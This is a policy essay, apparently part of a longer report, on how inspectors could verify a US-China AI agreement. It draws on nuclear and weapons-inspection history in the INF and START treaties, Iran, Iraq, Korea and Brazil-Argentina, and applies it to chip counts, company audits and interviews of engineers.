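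On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they did not agree on steps towards limiting arsenals, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. China has never been party to a treaty like START. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China also has less reason to accept limits, with more than 600 warheads against over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China and the United States would be starting an AI inspection system without the decades of mutual visits that American and Russian officials could draw on.

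### Counting missiles and judging AI work

Some AI inspections would resemble missile inspections closely, and others hardly at all.

| Task | What inspectors see | Time | What the host gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF visit to a missile base | Missiles from the outside, and spaces large enough to hide one | Up to 24 hours | Numbers and locations |
| New START warhead count | The warheads on one chosen missile | A single visit | The load on that missile, and declared loads for the rest of the base |
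| Resident inspectors at a missile factory | Large vehicles leaving the site | Years | The factory's output of large missiles |
| Chip count at a data centre | Racks and serial numbers | Hours to days | The size and layout of the cluster |
| Auditor inside an AI company | Code, messages, data and logs | Months | Training methods and plans |

Chip counting would fit the old rules well. Suppose an inspector needs ten minutes to check a server holding eight chips. A data centre with 10,000 chips would have 1,250 of these servers, so a ten-person team would need about 21 hours to check them all. Sampling would be much faster. If one server in 20 did not match the declaration, the team could check 100 at random in under two hours and have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. Inspectors would learn how big the cluster was, but nothing about how to train a model. They would need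 another way to find undeclared data centres.

Counting the warheads on a missile gave both sides a number to compare with the declaration, without teaching inspectors how to build one. Auditors who judge whether a company's research is forbidden have no such number, and they have to read the company's secrets to do the job.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about applying the nuclear experience to AI. He argues that governments accepted inspectors near their nuclear weapons, and that with enough preparation the problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than the ones they managed then. This preparation includes ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them, and a modest first system that governments could expand later. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the two superpowers inspected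 medium-range missiles before long-range ones. His argument is about checking chips, so it does not show that governments would tolerate auditors reading code.

Daley is more doubtful, because better access for AI verification gives inspectors more assurance but also reveals more secrets, and better AI tools let them infer more from whatever they see. He also thinks the incentives differ from those behind some nuclear treaties, which rested on rough equality because neither side could hope to escape the other's weapons. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to let its rival monitor it.

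Reciprocity would also be weaker if one side expected to learn more from the visits than the other. Under the INF Treaty, each side inspected missiles that both had agreed to scrap, so neither expected to gain much technology. If China believed that American AI companies were ahead, it would have good reason to keep issuing visas to American inspectors so that its own could keep visiting those companies. The United States would get less in return for its visas and might be the first to look for a reason to stop issuing them. Limiting visits to chip counts would reduce this imbalance, because the number of chips in a building is about equally useful to both sides.

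## IAEA inspectors in Iran

American and Soviet inspectors could count on getting visas partly because each government wanted to keep sending its own people to the other country. The inspectors who visit Iran work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-system body in Vienna, and Iran sends nobody abroad in exchange. They carry out checks called safeguards, looking for uranium or plutonium that a country without nuclear weapons may have diverted from power stations and laboratories to bombs. Iran and the agency have disagreed about access for two decades, first over individual inspectors, then over cameras, and since June 2025 over whole sites.

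### Iran's right to refuse an inspector

Most safeguards agreements follow one model text. Paragraph 9 of the model, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials reproduces, requires the IAEA to obtain a state's consent to each inspector. Article 9 of Iran's version, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), lets Iran object to an inspector when the IAEA proposes them or at any time afterwards, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hold up inspections, the IAEA's Director General can refer the matter to the 35-country Board of Governors "with a view to its taking appropriate action". The article does not specify how many refusals justify a referral or what action the Board may take.

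To designate inspectors under Article 85, the agency sends Iran each person's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and Iran has 30 days to reply. A person cannot become an inspector there if Iran doesn't reply, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention treats no reply as acceptance. Article 86 requires Iran to issue visas "as quickly as possible" but doesn't set a deadline or say how long they must last. Under Article 83, the agency must name the inspectors when it announces a visit, at least 24 hours ahead for the most sensitive plants and a week ahead for most others. Iran can still reject an inspector after receiving this notice, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow.

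The agency tightened these rules in the 1990s with the Additional Protocol, which it wrote after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Safeguards Agreement* (1998) is the version that EU states signed. Article 11 reverses the earlier rule on silence, so the agency can treat an inspector as accepted if it hears no objection within three months. Article 12 requires states to issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within one month of a request. Article 14 protects the agency's communications, including the automatic transmission of data from cameras and measuring devices. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that the protocol also gives inspectors short-notice access to suspect places that a state never declared.

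Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021. Since then the IAEA has had to rely on the weaker rules of its 1974 safeguards agreement with Iran.

Like Iran, the United States turns away some inspectors because of their nationality. American law bars citizens of countries the government designates as sponsors of terrorism, including Iran, from entering the United States to carry out IAEA inspections, according to FindLaw. It also requires American officials to accompany the agency's inspectors at all times.

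### Rejected inspectors in 2007 and 2023

In December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran for refusing to stop enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. A month later Iran rejected 38 inspectors. Inspectors need the host state's acceptance, but the agency could work around Iran's refusal. It said it still had enough inspectors designated for Iran, and the visits continued. In 2010 Iran barred two more inspectors, accusing them of writing a false report, but the agency stood by them.

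The refusals of September 2023 did more damage, although they involved fewer people. Days after the United States and three European governments criticised Iran at a Board meeting, Iran withdrew the designation of several inspectors who, according to the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Nuclear Engineering International reports that this removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. Grossi condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

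A year later the dispute was still unresolved, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi: We Have Reached Impasse on Safeguards Issues with Iran*. In November 2024 Iran offered to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. By then the agency had worked for over a year without people who knew the enrichment plants well enough to notice problems such as an unusual connection between two sets of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

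The earlier staffing estimates for AI auditors assumed that a host would reject 30 percent of nominees at random. Iran removed close to that share of the core group, but the inspectors it rejected were specialists. A host that did the same to AI auditors could accept 70 percent of nominees and still reject most of those who could tell a forbidden training method from a permitted one. START's narrow grounds for rejecting visiting inspectors would have prevented both of Iran's mass refusals.

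### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Inspectors cannot watch every container of uranium constantly, so they depend on what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored material or equipment has been. They weigh a container, measure the enrichment of the uranium inside and close it with a seal that shows damage if anyone opens it. If the seal is intact on the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. Cameras in tamper-resistant housings record whether anyone has moved equipment or opened a line of pipes. Article 29 of Iran's agreement treats these tools as a complement to measuring and accounting for the material, so they can keep earlier findings valid between visits but cannot replace the first visit.

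The 2015 nuclear deal extended monitoring to workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts but held no uranium. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of this and the other extra checks, including the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million a year. In February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions, Iran stopped these checks. Under an improvised arrangement with the agency, the cameras kept running, but Iran kept the recordings and promised to hand them over if governments revived the deal. The agency could not see what was happening in the workshops, but it might be able to find out later from the recordings.

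In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran had 27 of the cameras removed. The cameras required by the basic safeguards agreement stayed in place. Verification failed at the step of site access with equipment, and later visits could not make up for this because nobody had recorded how many centrifuges Iran was building. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) informed the Board that the agency was unable to provide any information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges, since it had not entered the workshops for five years.

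The IAEA continued its inspections during the pandemic, including in Iran. When governments closed their borders in 2020, it chartered aircraft for the first time in its history, and its inspectors quarantined before starting work. Seals and cameras provided some monitoring between visits. The United States and Russia stopped their New START inspections that spring and never resumed them. The IAEA continued because it had a legal duty to do so and host states were willing to admit its inspectors.

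### June 2025: the strikes and the withdrawal

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, the fourth it had declared. The agency asked to see the plant immediately and Iran agreed, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June and the agency cancelled the visit. The United States struck three sites on 22 June. Inspectors who were in Tehran when the war began stayed until it ended and left in early July.

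The war stopped the inspections before Iran had refused anything. The agency chose to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, and from then on Iran's refusal of access to sites also prevented inspections.

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on how inspections would resume at all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. The IAEA (2025) did not publish the text, saying that it dealt with carrying out safeguards. According to SpaceWar, Iran maintained that inspectors would need approval from its top security body, the Supreme National Security Council. If the council must approve each inspection, access depends more on Iran's consent than on the IAEA's right to inspect. The two sides probably understood the agreement differently when they signed it.

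Inspectors did get into some places, as the agency's reports from 2026 show.

| Period | What inspectors reached |
|---|---|
| Mid-June to late August 2025 | Nothing |
| Late August 2025 | The Bushehr nuclear power plant |
| October and November 2025 | Ten inspections at 7 of the 13 facilities that the June strikes had missed |
| Late November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | Five more of those 13, and a small site in Tehran |
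| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | Nothing |
| June 2026 | Bushehr |
| September 2026 | Bushehr |

The thirteenth facility was a power station in the early stages of construction and contained no nuclear material. Iran had declared 22 facilities in all, and no inspector entered any of the other nine during the period. Those nine were the new plant at Isfahan and the eight facilities that the agency believes the June strikes damaged.

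On 20 November 2025 the Board asked the agency to report on Iran's stock of enriched uranium, including its location. Iran replied the same day that it considered the Cairo agreement terminated. Iranian officials had already publicly called the agreement void, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

### Iran's case that safeguards had become untenable

In January 2026 the IAEA again asked Iran for inspections and a written account of the bombed sites. Iran answered on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its duty to cooperate under Article 3 of its safeguards agreement depend on the threats being removed. Iran was now giving inspectors access to neither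 the bombed sites nor the records about them.

Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, set out the legal argument in September in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). He cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover, respectively, treaty duties that events have made impossible to perform and fundamental changes of circumstances. He called safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible" and pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for the same reason.

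The security argument had some basis. American and Iranian negotiators met on 26 February 2026 with Grossi present, and technical talks were due to start the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped all its work in Iran for the second time. An Iranian official who had argued that month for opening Natanz to inspectors would have found it hard to do so again.

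But inability to comply does not explain everything Iran withheld. Iran does not need inspectors to report in writing where the uranium is, and Article 68 of the agreement requires such a report after a loss of material. Najafi also told the Board that Iran had never suspended its obligations but was unable to meet them, although his president had signed a law suspending cooperation fourteen months earlier.

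Bushehr is the best evidence against the claim. Iran reported four attacks on the site of the power plant there in March and April 2026, and the agency saw in satellite images that a structure about 350 metres from the reactor had been damaged. Yet inspectors worked there from 1 to 3 June, while the conflict continued, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), which thanks Iran for its cooperation. The comparison is imperfect because bombed tunnels and collapsed halls are more dangerous than a working power station. Bushehr is also the site where Iran has least to hide, because a reactor that burns imported low-enriched fuel reveals little about the country's capacity to make a bomb.

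### The June 2026 memorandum and the second half of the year

In mid-June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum agreeing in principle on how to end the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported on 24 June that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead and was working out the practical details. Those details were difficult because the agency considers that the 1974 agreement already entitles it to visit every declared facility, while Iran has offered to cooperate only as far as circumstances permit. In November Iran rejected what Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) called unlimited inspections.

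The competing readings were never tested. Najafi says that the United States broke the memorandum and resumed its attacks about three weeks after signing it, then added sanctions and restored a naval blockade. No bombed site had reopened under the memorandum by then.

The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Referral is the last sanction available under the safeguards agreement, and it did not get inspectors access. In its November report, the agency changed its tone and proposed "incremental steps" that could lead back to normal inspections. It was also "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan, which Iran had initially left undeclared and the agency had still never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about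 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

At the Board meeting that followed, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said no technical obstacle kept inspectors away (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Najafi answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect.

On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, set a different condition. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agency cannot demand inspections while it is unwilling to condemn the attacks. He added that Iran had no objection in principle to letting inspectors back into all its facilities, as before the war. Grossi had partly met Eslami's condition in June, when he told the Board that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo"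 (IAEA, 2026). But he had not condemned the United States or Israel by name. Both are members of the agency, and the United States also sits on its Board. On 7 December Eslami said that there were no IAEA inspectors in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

### What inspectors could still find out

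The agency's main worry is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 percent and bombs usually need about 90, but most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, so uranium at 60 percent needs little more. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg before the strikes and estimated the rest. The full stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's rough measure of 25 kg each.

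The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, so that it would notice a theft or diversion before anyone could build a weapon. By December 2026 it had not seen Iran's stock for almost 18 months. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not whether the vehicles were carrying any of it.

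If Iran let inspectors in tomorrow, they could weigh and measure whatever they found, but they might be unable to explain a gap. Suppose they counted 400 kg of the expected 440.9 kg. The missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, about enough for one bomb. It could be under a collapsed hall or hidden in a warehouse, and without seals or recordings, the inspectors couldn't tell which. They would have to dig, take samples, read Iran's operating records and question its staff, and some doubt would probably remain. The number of centrifuges Iran has built since 2021 is even harder to establish because inspectors have no starting figure.

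Continuity of knowledge would matter even more in an AI agreement. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after a long absence could recount the chips by serial number, but they could not find out what the chips had computed unless something had recorded it. If ten thousand H100s ran for as long as Iran's uranium went unmonitored, they would perform about 4.5 × 10^26 operations, some 450 times the training cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, and would pass the cap on the second day. Uranium is still uranium when inspectors return, but in their absence a finished model can be copied and the logs erased. Cameras and meters in data centres would therefore have to keep working during disputes like the one in which Iran took down the inspectors' cameras.

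### Whether inspections helped the bombers

Iranian officials and members of parliament have accused the agency of helping the attackers. They say that its critical reports gave Israel a pretext, since the bombing began the day after the Board's finding of non-compliance, and that information from inspections reached Israel and helped it choose targets. This suspicion was one reason for the July 2025 law.

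Grossi rejected the first charge. On American television that June, he asked who could believe that a report had started the war, and said the report had contained nothing new. He had also said during the war that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. The agency can answer the second charge by citing Article 5 of Iran's agreement, which forbids it to pass what it learns to any state or organisation, except that it may give the Board and certain staff what they need.

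Nobody has publicly shown that inspection data guided the bombs, and the attackers had other sources. Western intelligence services exposed the underground plant at Fordow in 2009, before inspectors had visited it. Iran says that the new plant at Isfahan was also attacked, and the agency does not know exactly where that plant is, so it could hardly have revealed the location. But the plant may stand among buildings that were targets anyway.

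Yet the exception in Article 5 makes Iran's fear reasonable. If Iran reported where its 440.9 kg of enriched uranium now is, the agency could pass the information to the Board without breaking its promise of confidentiality. The United States sits on the Board and has bombed Iran's nuclear sites in two successive years. The agency's quarterly reports, which the Board usually makes public, already list every declared facility by name and city.

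A register of AI data centres would raise the same problem between the United States and China, since inspectors would need the list to count chips, but a rival's air force or hackers could use it to find targets. Declaring large data centres would reveal little, because satellites can find them anyway, but declaring small or military ones would reveal much more. Choussat and Khoja's side argued, in reply to a reader, that refusing inspectors should be enough to justify sabotage. In Iran, the bombs fell on sites that inspectors had been visiting, and the United States and its allies have known less about the uranium ever since. A government that expects to be attacked after letting inspectors into its sites has good reason to keep them out, even if it has issued them visas.

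## UN inspectors in Iraq and neutral inspectors in Korea

Iraq accused UN weapons inspectors of spying for the United States long before Iran did, and it was partly right. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments, which usually kept paying their salaries. Many came from the United States and Britain, which had the specialists and wanted Iraq disarmed.

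### Iraq expels the Americans

On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer accept Americans on UNSCOM's teams. The Security Council responded by ordering all states to refuse entry to Iraqi officials who had obstructed the inspectors (Resolution 1137, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, 2003). Iraq expelled the Americans the next day. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, then withdrew nearly everyone else, because he would not let Iraq decide which nationalities could inspect it. A week later, after Russia mediated, Iraq let the whole team back in, including the Americans.

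When Iraq refused inspectors of one nationality, Butler treated it as refusing the inspection. An AI inspectorate would have good reason to do the same if China barred all American inspectors or the United States barred all Chinese ones, because either ban would exclude a large share of the people who understand frontier models.

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA for most of the 1990s, later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that some UNSCOM inspectors had come from intelligence services and performed "a sort of dual function", though he did not know how often. UNSCOM's teams flew in through Bahrain and held their briefings and debriefings at an American base there. Blix was not a neutral witness, because he disliked UNSCOM's aggressive style, which he called "Rambo". But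 the Security Council also concluded that it needed a new inspectorate with different staff.

### UN employees instead of borrowed experts

The Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999 and later put Blix in charge. Its staff had to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, according to the text in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*. Article 100 forbids them to take instructions from any government. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 people from 60 countries in Iraq, 84 of them inspectors, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). All were UN employees except aircrews and some support staff provided by New Zealand and Switzerland.

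Blix moved the transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus. He also wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors, so that governments could suggest sites but inspectors would not work for their agencies. He admitted that inspectors probably did tell a government whether its tip had led to anything.

Americans could still serve as inspectors, and Iraq could no longer object to them. Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) prints in full, let the inspectorates choose their own teams. It called for the most qualified and experienced experts available, whereas the 1999 resolution had called for staff from the broadest possible geographical base. These aims conflict when only a few countries have the experts, a problem that would be worse in AI than it was with missiles.

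Iraq often kept UNSCOM out of sites, but it never denied UNMOVIC access. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The improved access is hard to credit to the new contracts, because the United States was assembling an invasion force at the time, and Blix thought this was the main reason Iraq had let inspectors back at all.

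The inspectors' accounting method misled them. They took the weapons Iraq had possessed, subtracted those they knew it had used or destroyed, and asked where the rest were. Iraq had destroyed most of the rest in 1991 without inviting inspectors or keeping complete records. Blix had thought the Iraqis were good bookkeepers, so he became suspicious when the figures did not match. Choussat and Khoja's search for hidden AI chips relies on the same kind of subtraction. Some of the missing chips could be in a secret data centre, and others could be broken chips that a company threw away without recording it.

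### Scientists who would not travel

Resolution 1441 also gave inspectors unusually strong rights to question people. They could interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and help interviewees and their families leave the country. Iraq had to provide the names of everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes. Its first list, in December 2002, omitted people it had named in an earlier declaration.

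By 28 January 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 16 Iraqis for private interviews and had held none, according to the IAEA (2003). In a speech published by the United Nations, Blix told the Security Council that 10 of the 38 people asked had accepted by 7 March, seven of them in the previous week. When the inspectors left on 18 March, UNMOVIC had held 14 of the 54 private interviews it had requested. The nuclear inspectors did somewhat better. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes interviews with 17 people at places the agency chose. At first the interviewees insisted on having an Iraqi observer in the room. Later they came alone but wanted a tape recording, and in the end two agreed to speak without either. Most of the interviews helped the agency considerably despite the imperfect conditions.

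No scientist left Iraq for an interview, though the IAEA questioned three exiles who were already abroad. The UN considered Cyprus, Jordan and Turkey as hosts for 42 scientists and their families, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus would facilitate UN in Iraqi scientist interviews* (2002). The host country would have had to protect them, and the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, wanted assurances that they could get asylum or return safely (IAEA, statement of December 2002). The agency settled the location and the asylum guarantees only shortly before the inspections stopped, four months after the resolution.

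Iraq's government said that it was encouraging scientists to accept interviews. But the head of its monitoring directorate told reporters that nobody was prepared to go abroad, according to MEED's *Blix and El-Baradei brief UN on weapons inspections process*. In an AFP report carried by Dawn, a scientist named Faleh Hassan Hamza said that an American inspector had waited until the official escort left the room and then suggested he leave Iraq on the pretext of treatment for his wife's diabetes. Hamza called this "mafia behaviour" and said he would never leave, but he was speaking to reporters in Baghdad, where he could hardly have spoken differently.

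Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, claimed that Saddam Hussein had ordered any scientist who cooperated with inspectors to be killed along with their family, according to Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* (2003). Wolfowitz was making the case for a war, and much of the intelligence behind that case was wrong. But scientists had reason to be afraid even without an explicit order. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995 and helped inspectors understand Iraq's biological weapons work. He returned home the next year after Saddam promised him a pardon, and was killed within days.

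Blix resisted American pressure to take scientists abroad. MEED's *US to respond to Iraq declaration within days* reported him saying that he would not "abduct anybody" or run a "defection agency". He eventually accepted that he would have to ask, but told the Iraq Inquiry that he had never expected to learn much. The Americans were offering to take out as many as ten relatives per scientist, but he thought the government could still punish someone left behind. He noted that, inside Iraq, many scientists wanted an official present to witness that they had revealed nothing.

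Blix said in hindsight that the scientists, if interviewed abroad, would have told inspectors that they knew of no weapons. This would have been true, but Washington would probably not have believed it.

### Questioning AI engineers in a neutral country

Baker and colleagues propose interviews as one of six layers of verification for AI. They suggest better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse the technology. Interviewers could question AI staff in a neutral country, such as Switzerland.

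Experience in Iraq suggests that a neutral room would not be enough. The engineer's government would know who had gone, and China already requires the families of some AI executives to get approval before travelling. An agreement could guarantee exit for close relatives, as Resolution 1441 tried to do, but not for every cousin and friend. Negotiators would also have to settle the venue, asylum rights and travel documents before the first dispute, since the UN spent nearly all its time in Iraq negotiating these terms.

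Choosing people at random would help more. In Iraq, each scientist who agreed to a private interview visibly chose to cooperate with foreigners. If inspectors instead drew names from a company's staff list every year, an engineer who turned up would only be obeying the agreement. If ten of a company's 500 technical staff knew about a forbidden training run and inspectors interviewed 50 of the staff at random, they would have about a 65 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten. The person picked might still lie, and the company could rehearse answers with everyone on the list, but it would have to do this every year and hope that nobody revealed the run.

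The staff list would have to be complete. AI companies would find it harder than Iraq did to leave out important people, because many publish the names of everyone who worked on a model, and rival researchers know each other from conferences and previous jobs.

Interviews would still be much better at exposing a violation than at showing there was none, because an honest engineer with nothing to report and one concealing a secret training run would give the same denial. If a government treats every denial as evidence of a cover-up, as Washington did with Iraq, interviews will only increase its suspicion.

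### The neutral commission in Korea

The Korean armistice of July 1953 kept the warring countries' nationals off the inspection teams to avoid accusations of spying. It barred both sides from bringing in additional troops and weapons, though they could replace worn-out equipment piece for piece. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check compliance. Each side picked two countries that had not fought in the war to serve on it. The UN Command, which led the forces defending South Korea, chose Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia.

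The commission stationed inspection teams at ten ports of entry, five on each side of the line, and kept others in reserve. Each pair of countries supplied half of every team. According to Jonsson's article on the commission, the teams were to supervise traffic through the ports and could also carry out special inspections elsewhere if someone reported a violation.

In practice, Poland and Czechoslovakia were allies of the side that had picked them. With two votes on each side, the commission often could not agree on what its teams had seen or whether to investigate. In the North, the authorities controlled the teams' movements, and the UN Command accused the North of bringing in combat aircraft away from the ports. The Swedish member reported in 1954 that there had been no control in North Korea for "many months", according to *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a 1956 newspaper article. In the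 South, the teams could see much more of the traffic. The American military and the South Korean government regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors as spies, and in 1955 crowds of South Koreans demonstrated against them.

Sweden recommended abolishing the commission that year. By May 1956 only three teams remained on each side, according to the newspaper report *Korean Truce Supervision*. The US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* records that Sweden and Switzerland refused to leave unless both sides agreed, and that they were willing to accept a Communist proposal for a single team in each zone. The UN Command did not wait for them and on 31 May suspended the rules under which the teams worked in the South. In June all the teams withdrew to the demilitarized zone between the two armies.

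The Americans had a real complaint about the North, but they also wanted the inspectors gone because the armistice prevented them from bringing in more modern weapons. By 1956 neither side had much interest in letting the commission see what it was doing. In 1957 the United States announced that it would no longer observe the armistice's limit on weapons, and nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea the following year. Swiss and Swedish officers still serve at Panmunjom, on the border, although the commission lost its control functions in 1956, according to Dodis, a Swiss research centre that publishes diplomatic documents.

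An AI agreement could easily fail in the same way if Washington and Beijing each nominated friendly "neutral" countries. The inspectorate should hire its own staff, as UNMOVIC did, and its rules should let a team report what it has seen without needing a vote first.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina, by contrast, deliberately have each other's nationals inspect them. Both had pursued nuclear technology that could have led to a bomb. In July 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), for which Brazilians inspect Argentine facilities and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. In 2023 the agency had 100 inspectors, carried out 108 inspections and found no evidence that either country was breaking the agreement, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). That is about one inspection per inspector,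 and the inspectors can hold other jobs because their national authorities lend them to the agency when it needs them.

Using staff borrowed from governments discredited UNSCOM, but the practice causes little trouble between Argentina and Brazil, because each country's inspectors openly serve its own interests. The inspectors also work for a joint agency with a permanent staff, so the two governments can settle disputes there instead of at the inspected site. The IAEA inspects both countries too, so other governments don't have to rely on the two neighbours' own findings.

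This arrangement would suit chip counts in American and Chinese data centres, for which a US-China agency could keep a hundred part-time inspectors without taking them out of their careers. It would suit company audits less well, because American and Chinese AI companies are still rivals, whereas Brazil and Argentina had similar technology and had largely given up competing for a bomb by the time they created their agency. Their agency also came after the two governments had reconciled, so it is weak evidence that mutual inspection can create trust between countries that have none.

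### Inspectors from countries like Australia

In September 2026 the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposed a larger role for Australia in verifying an AI agreement. A country with frontier AI companies might inspect them leniently, or use inspections to learn its rivals' methods. Australia has no such companies to favour. It also has experience from hosting 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test-ban treaty, and its 160 data centres could be used to test verification methods.

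The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to trust Australia as much as Washington does, because Australia is a US ally, and suggests that Australia contribute to a multilateral body instead of acting as sole referee. Beijing would have a specific reason for distrust, since Australia shares intelligence with the United States and Britain, the two countries whose agents served on UNSCOM's teams. China might find Singapore, Switzerland or Brazil easier to accept.

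Inspectors from such countries would avoid some of the border problems. An Australian does not need Beijing's permission to leave home and is not subject to the American entry ban. But a neutral passport would not guarantee admission. Iran rejected experienced IAEA inspectors even though they worked for an international agency.

Their skills are a greater worry. Australia is attractive because it has no frontier companies, but for the same reason few people there have trained a frontier model. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million for its first four years, and it has agreed to carry out joint safety evaluations with Anthropic, an American company. An expert from a neutral country has probably learned the work at an American or Chinese company and may still own shares in it. Beijing would worry that a Swiss engineer who had spent ten years at Google might steal from DeepSeek while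 inspecting it, or be too lenient when inspecting Google.

A neutral inspectorate could more easily find the technicians to check seals, meters and serial numbers, who would fill most of the posts in the earlier staffing estimate. By early 2003 UNMOVIC had trained 380 people of 55 nationalities, many of them in courses of only a few weeks, though they already had relevant expertise. The 60 or so people needed to judge research inside companies would be much harder to find outside the United States and China.

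Inspectors from third countries would also lack the protection that reciprocity gave American and Soviet inspectors. If the United States turned away an Australian inspector, Australia would have no American inspectors to turn away in return.

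## American auditors, drug inspectors and export officers in China

American officials already inspect businesses in China without a treaty like those on missiles and chemical weapons. Accounting inspectors read the files of Chinese audit firms, drug inspectors visit factories, and export officers check how buyers use American technology. China has let them in largely because Chinese companies would otherwise have lost money.

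### Audit files in Hong Kong

Companies that sell shares in the United States must hire an outside auditor to check their accounts. Since 2002 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected those auditors, including those abroad. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for nearly 20 years it could not properly inspect auditors in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). In 2009 China's securities regulator restricted American access to audit papers on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and started a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB judged its access too limited and the pilot stalled. In 2021 the PCAOB complained that Chinese authorities would allow access only under a cooperative agreement, yet kept taking positions that prevented the two sides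 from concluding or honouring one.

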